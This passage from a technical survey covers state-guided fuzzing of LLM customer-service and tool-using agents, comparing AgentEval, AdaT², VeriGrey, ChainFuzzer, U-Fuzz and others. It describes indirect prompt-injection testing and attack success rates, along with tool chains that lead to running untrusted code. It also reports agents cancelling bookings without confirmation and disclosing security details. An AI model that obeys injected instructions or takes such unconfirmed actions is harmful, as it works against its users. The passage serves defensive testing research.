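Storing seeds helps most with faults that take several changes to a test to trigger. Suppose the harness sets a hidden flag when a customer asks to cancel twice, so that I, C, C, I, Y cancels a booking without a fresh confirmation. If the agent has never asked for confirmation twice in a row before, I, C, C, Y produces a new transition, and the fuzzer keeps it even though nothing went wrong. Adding one more I then triggers the fault. With ten kinds of message, 856 five-message sequences contain I, C and Y in that order. Starting from I, C, Y and adding one message at a time, the fuzzer needs at most 37 tests to find I, C, C, Y and, if it picks that seed next, at most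 46 more to find the fault. A tester that writes all its tests in advance has to make both changes at once.

### Choosing a state

Most selection rules favour states that the tests have seldom visited. Several come from Go-Explore, an exploration algorithm that keeps an archive of the states it has found and returns to them. *Dual-Scale World Models for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems* (2025) gives one version as

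P(s) ∝ 1 / visits(s)^α

where P(s) is the chance of choosing state s, and α sets how strongly the rule favours rare states. Suppose the tests have visited S1 36 times, S2 nine times and S3 once. With α = 1, the fuzzer picks S3 88 percent of the time and S1 only 2 percent. With α = 0.5, the shares are 67 and 11 percent, and with α = 0 all three states are equally likely. A newly found state has few visits, so the fuzzer soon returns to it.

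Some fuzzers choose the next state using rules written for the domain or by asking a language model which state looks promising. *FLARE* (2026) describes a fuzzer for systems of several cooperating agents. When a test increases coverage, the fuzzer raises the probability of selecting the test's seed and mutation again by a fixed step. Otherwise, it lowers both probabilities.

Rarity is a poor basis for choosing tests in two situations. A state may be rare only because the labeller misread one reply, so it makes sense to reach a new state a second time before running many tests on it. A common state may also be where mistakes do the most harm. The formula gives S2 a low priority because every customer who cancels passes through it, but a wrong step there loses a booking. A tester could multiply the weight of any state that comes just before an irreversible action.

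With agents, however, the test budget is often too small for the state-selection rule to matter much. In three of the four domains where Lin and colleagues tested AgentEval, its graphs averaged 30 to 43 activities, so visiting each one once would use most of the fifty-test budget. Liu and colleagues found little difference between selection rules for AFLNet even at 20 executions per second, so a tester with fifty tests can probably take the states in turn.

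### Getting back to the state

The simplest replay is a fixed script that sends the stored messages word for word. It is easy to write, and every test opens the same way. But the script can't adapt to the agent's replies. If the agent asks a question that wasn't in the recorded session, such as why the customer wants to cancel, the script still answers with the stored "yes".

An adaptive simulated user avoids this. It is a language model that is given the route and words each message to fit the agent's last reply, so it can give a reason and still reach the request for confirmation. AgentEval's runner, the component that executes its tests, works this way. However, the simulated user may be too cooperative. The stale yes depends on a bare "yes" after the list of bookings, but a model that produces sensible-sounding replies might write "yes, please cancel the first one". That is a new request,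 so the test would miss the fault. A tester can let the model adapt the messages along the route but send the mutated message exactly as written.

A snapshot makes the replay unnecessary, because the tester saves the session once in S2 and starts every test from a copy. If the route takes four turns and each test adds two, ten tests take 60 turns by replay and 24 from a snapshot. Every test also starts in S2, which a replay might not reach. However, the snapshot has to include the conversation, the database, the stored memory and any flags in the harness, so a tester who sees only the chat cannot take one.

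Some fuzzers combine copying and replay. U-Fuzz, which Meng, Tang and colleagues (2026) present in *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong*, tests how agents use their stored memory. It copies the memory where the system allows it and otherwise replays the whole history in a separate session. It runs the original query and the mutated one on separate copies, so that nothing the agent writes to memory in one run can affect the other.

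*StatePortal* (2026) constructs the starting point instead of recording it. A language model reads an interactive program's source code, with up to 16 turns to look things up, then writes a checkpoint and the operation to test from it. Using this approach on an agent would require access to the source code. It could also produce a state that no real conversation reaches, and a failure there might not matter to any customer.

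### Changing the next message

Mutations depend on the state because a message such as "Yes, go ahead" is ordinary in S2 but tests the agent's checks in S1. The machine records which messages customers usually send in each state, which helps in choosing mutations. The table gives examples for the airline agent.

| State | Mutation | What the customer does | What a correct agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
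| S0, unidentified | missing prerequisite | asks to cancel without giving a user ID | asks for the ID |
| S1, identified | confirmation given too early | writes "yes, go ahead" before requesting anything | asks what is wanted |
| S2, awaiting confirmation | withdrawn request | writes "actually, I'll keep it" | leaves the booking alone |
| S2, awaiting confirmation | change of subject | asks about baggage, then writes "yes" | checks what the yes refers to |
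| S2, awaiting confirmation | changed target | writes "yes, but the other booking" | asks her to confirm the other booking |
| S3, cancelled | repeated action | asks to cancel the same booking again | says it is already cancelled and issues no second refund |

A tester can write such a list by hand or have a language model invent mutations for each state. *AdaT²* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system, from largely the same team as AgentEval, with a fixed catalogue of 91 instructions, such as leaving out a required input, setting a number to zero or approving only part of a proposed change. Not every instruction fits every situation. A change of cabin class, for example, has no number to set to zero.

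Under the airline's policy, all flights in a reservation must be in the same cabin class. In one AdaT² test, the customer proposes moving two business-class flights to economy, then approves the change for the first flight only and asks whether that is possible. The agent should say no. If the customer had asked only to change both flights, or only to change the first, the test would not have checked how the agent handles partial consent.

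U-Fuzz makes one change per test, either to the query or to the memory, so that any difference in behaviour can be traced to that change. It stores useful mutants as seeds, so changes can build up over several rounds. For a conversational agent, the same rule means altering one turn at a time. But an agent's replies vary even when its input stays the same, so a tester would have to repeat the unmutated session a few times before attributing a difference to the mutation.

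### How AgentEval plans its tests

AgentEval carries out the first half of the loop using only the chat. The first four of its twelve exploratory sessions have set purposes. In the first, it asks the agent what it can do and what information it needs. In the next two, it takes an ordinary task to the end, so the log contains complete routes. In the fourth, it repeats an earlier request, word for word or slightly rephrased, to see whether the agent asks for the same information and reaches the same outcome.

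The other eight sessions are free exploration. Before each one, a language model acting as planner reads the earlier sessions and picks a behaviour that they cover poorly. The same model then holds the conversation as the driver. The banking agent offers more services than the others, so AgentEval explores it in sixteen sessions of up to ten turns, instead of twelve sessions of up to six turns.

AgentEval then builds its directly-follows graph and goes through the nodes a few at a time until it has fifty boundary tests. It targets only nodes, because every edge, entry point and end point involves at least one. For each group of nodes, the language model reads the recorded sessions, a summary of the graph and the behaviour seen at those nodes, then writes tests that disturb the workflow near them. Each test has a goal, suggested messages, criteria for passing and failing, and a turn limit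 of at most ten. AgentEval discards a test if it repeats an accepted one or cites sessions unrelated to its target.

When a test needs earlier turns, its suggested messages begin with the route to the target node. Some tests need no earlier turns, such as one that targets the node where the airline agent shows the details of a reservation. In its only suggested message, the customer gives her user ID and asks for the details of "my reservation" without saying which one. The agent passes if it asks which reservation she means or offers to look it up. Choosing targets from a graph therefore does not guarantee that the tests go deep into a conversation.

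AgentEval does not check during the run whether the simulated user has reached the target. A separate language model, the judge, reads the finished session and can return "inconclusive" if the agent never got to the relevant point.

### What the graph added

Lin and colleagues tested AgentEval on the four text-based agents of τ³-bench, which work in airline, retail, telecom and banking customer service. They compared it with three simpler ways of writing boundary tests from the same kind of exploration:

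- Prompting alone gave the language model the recorded sessions but no graph.
- Random turns told it to disturb the workflow at a turn drawn at random from the sessions.
- The graph summary put the graph into the prompt as text but assigned no targets.

The main measure was the number of distinct workflow boundaries the tests covered, counted by a second language model with access to the agent's code. The table gives means and standard deviations over five repetitions. The totals are sums of the four means, and the last column adds up the human-confirmed faults per repetition.

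| Method | Airline | Retail | Telecom | Banking | Total boundaries | Confirmed faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentEval | 46.0 ± 6.2 | 42.6 ± 6.2 | 38.8 ± 4.1 | 42.4 ± 3.4 | 169.8 | 8.6 |
| Graph summary | 41.0 ± 6.4 | 35.6 ± 6.7 | 36.8 ± 5.2 | 37.4 ± 3.0 | 150.8 | 4.2 |
| Prompting alone | 36.4 ± 3.8 | 36.2 ± 3.1 | 38.2 ± 5.8 | 39.0 ± 4.1 | 149.8 | 6.4 |
| Random turns | 31.2 ± 5.3 | 31.6 ± 3.2 | 28.0 ± 4.7 | 36.2 ± 7.0 | 127.0 | 7.8 |

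AgentEval covered 2.0 to 7.0 more boundaries per agent than the graph summary and 0.6 to 9.6 more than prompting alone. Most of these margins are small next to standard deviations of about 3 to 6. Only the airline margin over prompting alone and the banking margin over the graph summary would pass a standard significance test. But AgentEval led in all eight comparisons, and over the four agents together it leads the two alternatives by 19 and 20 boundaries, roughly three times the standard error. So the targets probably raise the count, by about 13 percent.

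The graph made much less difference when the model only received it as a text summary, with a total just one boundary higher than with no graph. The larger gain seems to come from making the test writer visit every part of the workflow.

The counting method also favours this kind of spread. Two tests count as one boundary only if they share the same workflow, rule, kind of disturbance and success criteria. A test writer who attacks one confirmation rule in three ways therefore gets credit for three boundaries.

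### Do more boundaries mean more faults?

In this experiment, covering more boundaries was only weakly related to finding more confirmed faults. Random turns covered the fewest boundaries but found the second-most faults, while the graph summary came second in boundaries and last in faults. AgentEval led in both, but its lead over random turns was only 0.8 faults per repetition, about half the standard error of that difference. Its lead over the graph summary was 4.4 faults per repetition and is much more likely to be real.

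One possible explanation is that repetition helps. Depending on the domain, 21 to 43 percent of the valid random-turn tests covered the same boundary as another test, compared with 5 to 19 percent for AgentEval. If an agent breaks a rule in one session out of ten, a single test has a 10 percent chance of finding the fault. Three differently worded tests of the same boundary have a 27 percent chance, but they add only one to the boundary count.

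The fault figures are biased in the other direction because they count test runs that revealed a fault, so three tests that expose the same premature cancellation add three to the total. Random turns produced many duplicates and may have found fewer than 7.8 different faults. The numbers are also small, and random turns found no faults in the retail agent in any repetition. A boundary count is therefore a reasonable way to check that a test suite covers every part of the agent, but it is not evidence that one method finds more faults than another.

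The faults are serious enough to justify the search. Besides the airline agent's $8,872 cancellation, the boundary tests exposed a similar fault in the retail agent, which cancelled a $360.55 order before asking for confirmation and then said it could not undo it. The banking agent closed a credit-card account while a replacement card was in the post, even though its search had returned the rule against doing so. When a user gave the wrong security details for a new debit card, the same agent told the user the correct ones.

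One round of boundary testing, including exploration, took from 36 minutes for the retail agent to 108 minutes for the banking agent. In each domain, the four methods differed by at most nine minutes. Building the graph therefore adds little time, which is a reason to use it even if the benefit is modest.

### Other models behind the tests

The state in a tester's model need not be a state of the agent. Sotillo del Horno, del Pozzo and colleagues presented an earlier black-box explorer in *Automated Exploration of Conversational Agents for the Synthesis of Testing Profiles* (ICTSS 2025). A language model talks to a deployed chatbot and extracts a model of what the chatbot can do. The explorer uses this model to write profiles for a simulated user, who then holds focused conversations with the chatbot. Sotillo del Horno and colleagues report that the models were accurate and that the conversations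 revealed existing errors.

*TRACER*, which appears to be the tool from this work, runs three exploratory sessions of up to eight turns by default. It first sends a few confusing messages to learn the chatbot's fallback reply, which the chatbot gives when it doesn't understand. If the chatbot gives this reply later, TRACER rephrases its message once and then changes the subject. After each session, it extracts the functions it discovered and explores them further in the next.

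TRACER produces a graph of functions. For a pizza shop, showing the menu leads to ordering a standard or custom pizza, then to drinks, then to an order summary. According to TRACER's documentation, the graph is mainly there to help people see the functions, and the profiles are the main output. A profile gives the simulated user a goal and some background, such as ordering a large pizza with two toppings. It does not take the user to a chosen state and change the next message there. This kind of exploration can show whether ordinary tasks work, but it would find the stale yes only if the simulated user happened to change her mind.

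eBay's Neo uses the word "state" for something different again. Wang, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Neo*, define it as a vector:

S = ⟨F, I, T, FB⟩

F specifies whether the next question starts a topic, follows up, switches topic or repeats. I is the type of intent, from routine to malicious. T is the tone, from −10 (angry) to +10 (pleased), and FB records whether the agent's last answer was a success or a failure. Neo draws the next values at random, with probabilities that depend on the test's purpose and the feedback. After a failure, for example, Neo is more likely to repeat or rephrase the question.

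Three of the four parts of Neo's vector describe the simulated customer, and the fourth is a single bit about the agent. The vector is therefore the same in S1 and S2 if the airline agent has just answered a polite routine question correctly. Neo can systematically vary conversation style, but it can't detect when a yes would be premature.

In a security test of an eBay assistant for sellers, six people and Neo each wrote 120 malicious questions. The people caused seven failures in about five hours, and Neo caused four in about 30 minutes. All eleven failures came from mixed attacks, which combine several kinds of harmful or emotional content. The success rates on these attacks were close, at 21 percent of the people's 33 and 17 percent of Neo's 24. Because the test used separate questions, it provides no evidence about faults that need a particular sequence.

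### Has anyone closed the loop?

AgentEval builds its graph once and fixes all its targets before it runs a test. If a test uncovers a new state, no later test goes there. Lin and colleagues list this as one of three problems that led them to AdaT². The second is that a single node may contain several boundaries without specifying the correct behaviour at any of them, so the test writer has to guess it. The third is that the graph's size limits the number of targets.

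AdaT² uses the results of earlier tests but does not use the graph. It extracts statements from the agent's replies, such as "all flights in a reservation must have the same cabin class", and combines them with the 91 instructions. In the retail domain, 126 statements and 91 instructions give 11,466 pairs, but one run may try at most 400. AdaT² picks the statement that least resembles those it has tested. It chooses the instruction with a bandit algorithm, which balances instructions that have worked well against those it has rarely tried.

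The algorithm learns from whether the instruction fitted the statement and from the judge's verdict. An instruction gets the highest reward when the agent passes the test and none when it fails, which is unusual for a fuzzer. Lin and colleagues chose this scheme because a failed test is often badly written and they assume that real faults are rare. As a result, AdaT² moves away from instructions that expose faults.

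Feedback from test results seems to add little. AdaT² needed about 52 attempts to write 50 tests for the airline agent, compared with about 75 when it chose pairs at random. But a version that kept the initial ranking of instructions and never learned from results needed about 55, and in the retail domain it needed slightly fewer attempts than AdaT². Most of the saving therefore came from what the developers had built in beforehand.

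Lin and colleagues also made 16 faulty copies of the airline and retail agents, rewriting one passage of the policy in each, and tested which faults each method could detect. AdaT² detected 12 of the 16. A new implementation of AgentEval detected seven, as did a language model that wrote tests directly from the recorded sessions, without a graph or statements. This is a second sign that the graph helps more with boundary counts than with finding faults.

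AdaT² had more than three times as many tests as AgentEval, which may explain much of its lead. On the unaltered agents in all four domains, a person confirmed faults in 12 runs from AdaT²'s 1,176 tests (1.0 percent) and in six from AgentEval's 350 (1.7 percent). These rates give no indication that an individual AdaT² test is more likely to find a fault than an AgentEval test.

*Model-Enhanced LLM-Driven VUI Testing of VPA Apps* (Li, Bu and colleagues, 2024) introduces Elevate, a voice-app tester that updates its state machine as it runs. Elevate continues from the app's current state and doesn't pick a distant state to return to.

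*Large Empirical Case Study* (Bhatt, Wood and colleagues, 2026) is the closest match for a tool-using agent. It adapts Go-Explore to look for prompt injection, where instructions hidden in a file or web page take over the agent. The search picks a rarely visited state, restores a snapshot, tries mutated actions and archives any new states. In the simplest version, a state is just the tools that the agent has called, so the tester needs to see the tool calls as well as the chat. Refused requests tend to look alike because the agent calls no tool for them. The number of suspicious sessions in a run ranged from 0 to 16 depending on the random seed, and the agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old model. The experiment is a working example of the loop, but its results are too noisy to show whether the states improved the search.

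| System | Chooses a state | Returns to it | Changes the input there | Updates its model during testing | Reuses new sessions as seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentEval | each node in turn | adaptive simulated user | yes | no | no |
| AdaT² | no, a statement | fixed script | yes | only its scores for instructions | no |
| TRACER | no | no | no | during exploration only | no |
| Neo | no | no | varies topic, intent and tone | only the simulated customer's state | no |
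| Elevate | no | no | picks a seldom-used input | yes | no |
| Bhatt and colleagues | seldom-visited ones | snapshot | yes | yes | yes |
| U-Fuzz | a stored memory | copy or replay | yes | tracks coverage, no state machine | yes |

FLARE also uses coverage feedback to choose seeds, but it measures coverage against a set of legal paths that it works out before testing. *When Fuzzing Becomes Agentic* presents a closed loop with inferred states in which an AI agent fuzzes a chess environment. *ToFu* (2026) covers fuzzing individual tools. It leaves sequences of tool calls to future work and describes choosing useful sequences as an open problem.

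As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a fuzzer that runs the whole loop on a conversational agent through chat alone. AgentEval would need few changes to do so. Its fifty boundary tests can produce up to 500 turns, about seven times as many as its exploration of the airline agent, and it already uses a language model to label turns. It does not currently add these test sessions to its graph. To do so, it would have to keep its list of labels fixed between rounds, so that a new node represents new behaviour rather than a new label for old behaviour.

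## What does the tester gain by seeing tool calls, memory or code?

A tester who sees only the chat, as in AgentEval, can't tell whether the agent actually made a cancellation or only said it did. Developers who test their own agent can also log its tool calls, inspect its stored memory and read its source code. A fuzzer can use any of these to decide which tests to keep, but they expose different faults.

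### Why code coverage says little about an agent

In an ordinary program, running a new branch of the code usually means new behaviour. *VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this link is much weaker in an agent. Its example is a coding agent with one tool for reading files and another for writing them. The agent runs the same code for both calls, although only writing changes anything. Likewise, the same code runs whether the model chooses to read a harmless file or a list of passwords.

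Branch coverage can also miss a fault in the harness, such as the uncleared flag that causes the stale yes. The harness has one branch for a yes with the flag set and another for a yes without it. The session I, C, Y covers the first, and a single Y covers the second. The missing line that should clear the flag has no branch of its own, so a test suite can cover every branch without ever sending I, C, I, Y.

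*FLARE* compares its own fuzzer with three others on small multi-agent applications. On one of these, a workflow designer, all four fuzzers ran every statement and every branch. FLARE's fuzzer also reported five failures there that were not crashes, in which agents did a task wrongly, misused a tool or did not finish properly. The other three can detect only crashes, so they would have passed the same runs.

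Code coverage can still show what the tests have left out. Xiong and colleagues examined ten large open-source agents and identified the harness code that depends on the model's output, such as code that parses a tool call or applies a guardrail. It made up 22 percent of the lines and 32 percent of the branches on average, and the developers' tests ran only 41 percent of those branches. Tests that Xiong and colleagues generated to reach more of this code exposed 122 bugs, 88 of them previously unknown.

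Coverage also works well for fuzzing a single tool. *ToFu* presents a fuzzer for tools on servers that follow the Model Context Protocol, a standard for offering tools to agents. The fuzzer calls each tool directly, without a language model, and makes about 43 calls per second. It keeps arguments that reach new code and checks whether the tool did something its description rules out. On 273 servers, it found 253 bugs that the researchers confirmed by hand, 231 of them within the first minute of fuzzing a tool.

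ToFu leaves sequences of calls to future work, so it can miss bugs that appear only when one call creates a resource and a later call changes or deletes it. Its developers suggest starting from identifiers that one tool returns and another accepts. Even that extension would not find the stale yes, because the cancellation tool works correctly and the fault is in the agent's decision to call it.

### Keeping new sequences of tool calls

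VeriGrey tracks tool calls instead of branches. Its basic loop is similar to that of AFLNet, which two of its five developers, Böhme and Roychoudhury, also built. VeriGrey wraps every tool to log each call before the tool runs. If a test produces a new sequence of calls, VeriGrey keeps it as a seed. The seed then gets one mutation for a new tool, one for a new transition from one tool to another, and one for the new sequence as a whole.

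Zhang and colleagues tested for indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in data that the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office work, messaging, travel booking and banking, with 97 user tasks and an average of 8.7 attacker goals for each. The fuzzer could run the agent up to 100 times per task, and its score is the share of attacker goals that the agent carried out at least once.

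| Model in the agent | Black-box baseline | VeriGrey |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37.7% | 70.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.8% | 47.4% |
| Qwen-3 235B | 67.6% | 81.7% |

With GPT-4.1, VeriGrey scored 33 percentage points higher than the baseline, nearly doubling its score. But the baseline ignores the tool calls and also uses a simpler method to mutate the injected text. Zhang and colleagues wrote the baseline themselves because a published rival's code was unavailable.

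An ablation with GPT-4.1 measured the effects of VeriGrey's tool-call feedback and its special mutation method separately. VeriGrey's score fell from 70.7 to 59.6 percent without the feedback, and to 44.0 percent with the feedback but without the mutation method. Most of the advantage therefore comes from how VeriGrey writes its tests, and roughly a third comes from the feedback.

The feedback mattered most for hard goals, which need more steps or more sensitive actions. Without it, the score on these goals halved, from 43.3 to 21.6 percent, while the score on easy goals fell only from 88.1 to 79.1 percent. This fits the way VeriGrey uses feedback. If a test gets the agent through only two of five steps, it fails, but VeriGrey keeps it and builds on it because it produced a new sequence.

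The ablation doesn't show how much of the 11-point difference is due to the rule for keeping seeds. VeriGrey also passes the logged calls to the language model that writes the next mutation. The version without feedback apparently lacked both the rule and the logged calls, so some of the difference may come from giving the language model this extra information. The three models tested are well behind current ones, so the effect on newer agents could be larger or smaller.

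### A set of sequences or a state machine?

Whether the tester can see the airline agent's stale yes in the log depends on a detail of the agent's behaviour. Suppose the fuzzer has already run the normal cancellation. The table compares only the tool names from that run with those from three faulty sessions.

| Session | Tool calls | New transition? | New sequence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal cancellation (I, C, Y) | `get_user_details`, `get_reservation_details`, `cancel_reservation` | already stored | already stored |
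| Stale yes, and the agent looks the customer up again | `get_user_details`, `get_reservation_details`, `get_user_details`, `cancel_reservation` | yes | yes |
| Stale yes, and the agent repeats the list from the conversation | same as normal | no | no |
| The customer says no and the agent cancels anyway | same as normal | no | no |

The fuzzer keeps the first faulty session and discards the other two. Comparing the arguments of the tool calls as well would not help, since all four sessions cancel the same booking. A machine whose symbols include the customer's messages would record both discarded sessions as new behaviour. A tester who can see the tool calls therefore still needs to label the chat.

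A set of sequences has an advantage over an inferred machine because it needs no merging. Merging hides the difference between the two lists of bookings in the directly-follows graph. A stored sequence keeps the whole history and contains no assumptions about hidden state that could be wrong.

A log alone doesn't guide the fuzzer to new tests. The fuzzer can rerun an old test, but it can't detect when the end of one session leaves the agent in the same state as the middle of another. With an inferred state machine, it can follow the first session to that state and continue with a message from the second, producing a conversation that isn't in the log.

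The number of possible sequences also grows quickly with length. The airline agent's 13 tools allow 169 sequences of two calls, 2,197 of three and 371,293 of five. An agent that looks up four bookings instead of three produces a new sequence, but hardly a new kind of behaviour. A fuzzer that kept every new sequence would have kept 78 percent of the airline sessions that Cho and colleagues studied. (Their symbols include messages, so the share for tool calls alone would be lower.) VeriGrey makes the problem worse if it compares complete log entries, because each entry includes the call's arguments, so two runs that search for slightly different phrases would count as different.

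The reward for new transitions partly offsets this, since there are only so many pairs of tools to find. The pairs seen so far are effectively a directly-follows graph over the tools, used only to judge whether a transition is new. A fuzzer could also use the tool sequences to decide which sessions to keep, and an inferred state machine to decide where the next test should start. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have compared guidance from sequences with guidance from a state machine on the same agent.

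### Following data from one tool to another

Some faults depend on what passes from one tool call to the next. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that searches the web for a fix, downloads it, saves it to a file and runs it. Each step makes sense for the task, but together they run a stranger's code on the user's machine.

An earlier fuzzer, AgentFuzz, steered its tests towards risky operations in an agent's code. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, report that it found 34 new vulnerabilities across 20 open-source agent applications. Wu and colleagues class it with methods that test one tool at a time. Their own fuzzer works out a chain of tools first:

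1. It reads the tools' source code and finds those whose inputs can reach a risky operation, such as running a command or querying a database.
2. It works backwards to the tools that could supply those inputs. One tool may return a value that the next accepts, or it may save something in a file or database that a later tool reads. A language model then discards implausible combinations.
3. It writes a request meant to make the agent call the tools in that order, compares the log with the intended chain, and repairs the request at the point where they diverge. It accepts the request after five successful runs in a row.
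4. It feeds harmful test data into the chain and checks for an unsafe effect at the end.

Wu and colleagues ran ChainFuzzer on 20 popular applications with 998 tools, using GPT-5.1 as the agents' model. It identified 199 risky tools and 2,388 chains, and wrote reliable requests for 2,213 of the chains. It confirmed 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the 20 applications, and 302 of these (82.74 percent) needed more than one tool. Testing took an average of 3.4 hours and 11,800 tool calls per application. The researchers checked 200 of the chains by hand and found that 91.5 percent were correct from end to end.

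The third step serves the same purpose as a route in a state machine, and much of the result depends on it. On the 200 sampled chains, the agent completed the whole chain in only 27 percent of runs with the first draft of the request, compared with 95 percent after repair. With repair switched off, ChainFuzzer found 96 vulnerabilities instead of 365. Without the search for chains, it found 63, equal to the number of single-tool vulnerabilities in the full run.

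The route is artificial, though. The request lists, step by step, which tools the agent should use, so a high success rate doesn't mean that ordinary users would set off the same chain. Well over half of the vulnerabilities (225) also depend on the user being the attacker. The 82.74 percent needs care too, because there are more vulnerabilities than risky tools. Some vulnerabilities must therefore end at the same tool, and a single repair there might remove several. Wu and colleagues did not run any other fuzzer on these applications for comparison.

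Tracking data flow wouldn't expose the customer's stale yes, because her yes doesn't supply any of the tool's arguments and the reservation code comes from the same record whether she agreed or not. The method is better suited to catching wrong amounts. If a refund of $8,000 did not come from the price in the booking record, the trace would show it.

### Coverage of what the developer declared

Testers can use logs and data flows to see what happened or could happen, but they also want to know how much remains untested. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that agent testing has no widely accepted standard for measuring this, and that practitioners rely on project-specific judgements.

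The simplest candidate measure is the share of an agent's tools that the tests have called. *AgentAssay* (2026) combines it with four others. The normal airline cancellation calls three of 13 tools, or 23 percent, and adding the stale yes does not raise that share. *AgentAssay* notes that one trivial call to a tool counts as much as many varied ones.

Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, use a finer list. They use the code of a multi-agent system to extract a graph of its agents, the tools each agent may call, the tools it must not call, and the handoffs between agents. Each item on the list needs its own evidence from a run. Ten systems gave 403 items. A language model wrote a user message for each item and revised the message up to four times if the log showed it had missed.

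The tests triggered 45 of the 65 permitted tool uses and 31 of the 41 handoffs. Targets farther from the start were clearly harder to reach. In the four systems where every tool was at most one handoff away, the tests triggered all seven permitted uses. In one research system, they failed to trigger three of the five permitted uses, all three of them two handoffs away. Each test tried to reach these targets with a newly written message, and a stored route should help in that situation.

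The forbidden calls are the most useful for finding faults. Agents attempted 23 of the 248, and the log records which agent tried to call which tool. The other 225 are harder to interpret, because the message may simply not have given the agent enough reason to make the call. Kahani and Bagherzadeh ran each test set once, on the small model GPT-4.1-mini.

Written instructions can also provide a list of what to test. *Skill Coverage* (Tan, Huang and Sun, 2026) splits skills, which are reusable instructions for an agent, into constraints that specify what the agent should do under a certain condition. Agents' runs on a public benchmark covered only 39 to 46 percent of these constraints on average. A run that never meets a constraint's condition doesn't show whether the agent would obey it. For example, "get an explicit yes before cancelling" stays untested until a customer asks to cancel.

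FLARE uses a language model to derive its list from source code. One part of the list contains each agent's tasks and three kinds of misbehaviour, such as endless loops. The other part contains the legal orders of the agents' turns. For example, one application makes short videos with a script writer, a voice actor, a graphic designer and a director. If the voice actor and the designer may work in either order, the application has two legal orders. FLARE measures coverage as the share of the list that its runs have matched, and uses this measure to guide its choice of seeds.

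On 16 applications, FLARE covered 96.9 percent of the legal paths, compared with 87.4 percent for the best of three older fuzzers. On the agents' own tasks the difference was negligible (91.1 against 90.1 percent). FLARE reported 61 failures, of which five were crashes, while the others reported between two and six crashes each. These counts are weak evidence for the value of coverage, because only FLARE could recognise the 56 failures that weren't crashes. With Gemini 3 Pro in place of GPT-4.1, FLARE's coverage of the legal paths fell to 90.6 percent, but the number of failures other than crashes rose from 56 to 67. The new model both drew up the list of legal paths and judged the runs, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of coverage, but it gives no reason to think that higher coverage means more faults found.

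FLARE also differs from a conversation fuzzer by keeping the user's request fixed, because a different request would need a different description of correct behaviour. It changes an agent's model or the randomness of its replies, and sometimes the order in which the agents are listed. These changes can expose agents that coordinate badly, but they can't expose a fault that depends on what the customer says next.

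A list of legal behaviour is also limited as a guide because reaching forbidden behaviour, such as an unconfirmed cancellation, adds no coverage. An inferred machine can gain a new transition when the agent does something forbidden, but it includes only behaviour already seen in a session. A tester with access to the code could use the declared list to choose targets and the inferred machine to reach them.

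### Changing what the agent remembers

Stored memory adds state that may be many sessions old. Memory systems for agents save short entries and retrieve the few that best match a new question. U-Fuzz, the fuzzer by Meng and colleagues, looks for cases in which the entries are correct but the agent uses them wrongly. For example, an agent may find a customer's address when she asks one way but miss it when she rephrases the question, or it may store her new address but still rank the old one first.

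U-Fuzz changes a question by rewording it, asking about something else in memory, or asking about something the memory does not contain. It changes the memory by updating an entry, deleting one, or changing one unrelated to the question. For each seed, it tries every change that applies before it repeats any.

When U-Fuzz can see which entries the system retrieves, it keeps a test that retrieves an entry for the first time or retrieves a new combination of entries. It prioritizes rewordings that change the ranking a lot. Test failures do not influence the search.

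Meng and colleagues compared it with a fuzzer that rewards only newly reached entries, and with a language model that chooses mutations without guidance. The table gives the average number of distinct failures in 8,000 runs on LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations, with the share of entries reached in brackets.

| Memory system | Unguided model | Coverage only | U-Fuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 22.0 (0.47) | 27.7 (0.59) | 45.3 (0.62) |
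| A-Mem | 29.7 (0.39) | 31.3 (0.54) | 73.3 (0.55) |
| Graphiti | 27.3 (0.35) | 30.3 (0.47) | 62.0 (0.46) |
| MemOS | 26.0 (0.45) | 30.0 (0.65) | 53.7 (0.67) |

The fuzzer rewarded only for coverage reached a share of entries 12 to 20 percentage points higher than the unguided model did, but it found only two to six more failures. U-Fuzz reached almost the same share as the coverage-only fuzzer and found 1.6 to 2.3 times as many failures. On Graphiti, U-Fuzz reached slightly fewer entries but found twice as many failures.

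Some of U-Fuzz's lead may come from its orderly schedule of changes rather than the richer feedback. Either way, reaching an entry once is a poor test of how the agent uses it. The same should be true of states. For example, a single ordinary confirmation covers S2 but doesn't test a withdrawn request or a change of subject.

Seeing the retrieved entries also changes what counts as a failure. U-Fuzz reports a failure when an outdated entry ranks above the current one, even if the agent then answers correctly. Such cases warn the developer, but no customer would have noticed them, so the counts in the table include failures that a tester who sees only the chat could not confirm.

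Meng and colleagues then hid the retrieval on two of the memory systems and ran the agents on GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. U-Fuzz now kept tests that produced a new kind of response. In 2,000 runs, it still found more failures than random mutation or the unguided model. They did not run the version with visible retrieval on the same models and budget, so it is unknown how many failures U-Fuzz missed because retrieval was hidden. Hiding retrieval clearly made diagnosis harder, because U-Fuzz could not determine from the answer alone whether the agent had retrieved the wrong entry or misread the right one. A developer would fix those two faults in different places.

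## How does the tester decide that a session has failed?

Protocol fuzzers look for crashes, but an agent that does something wrong usually keeps responding. *PRISM* (2026) evaluated 35 enterprise agents and sorted most of the faults seen in production into four classes, none of which is a crash: the agent skips a required tool call, breaks an explicit rule, takes steps in the wrong order, or jumps to the end of a workflow. Testers call the difficulty of telling correct from incorrect behaviour the oracle problem.

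An inferred state machine does not solve this problem, because it records whatever the agent does, including its faults. If the stale yes happened during exploration, the machine has a transition from the list of bookings to the cancellation, and a later session with the same fault will match it. If it did not happen during exploration, the transition is new, but new behaviour is often correct. In traditional model-based testing, a person writes the model, so testers can use it as the standard of correctness. Lin and colleagues point out that a graph mined from the agent can guide the tests but cannot be used to decide whether they passed. At most, it can show what changed between two releases.

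The standard for failure has to come from another source: a language model with written criteria, the expected contents of the database, rules taken from the policy, or sessions already known to be correct.

### A judge that reads the transcript

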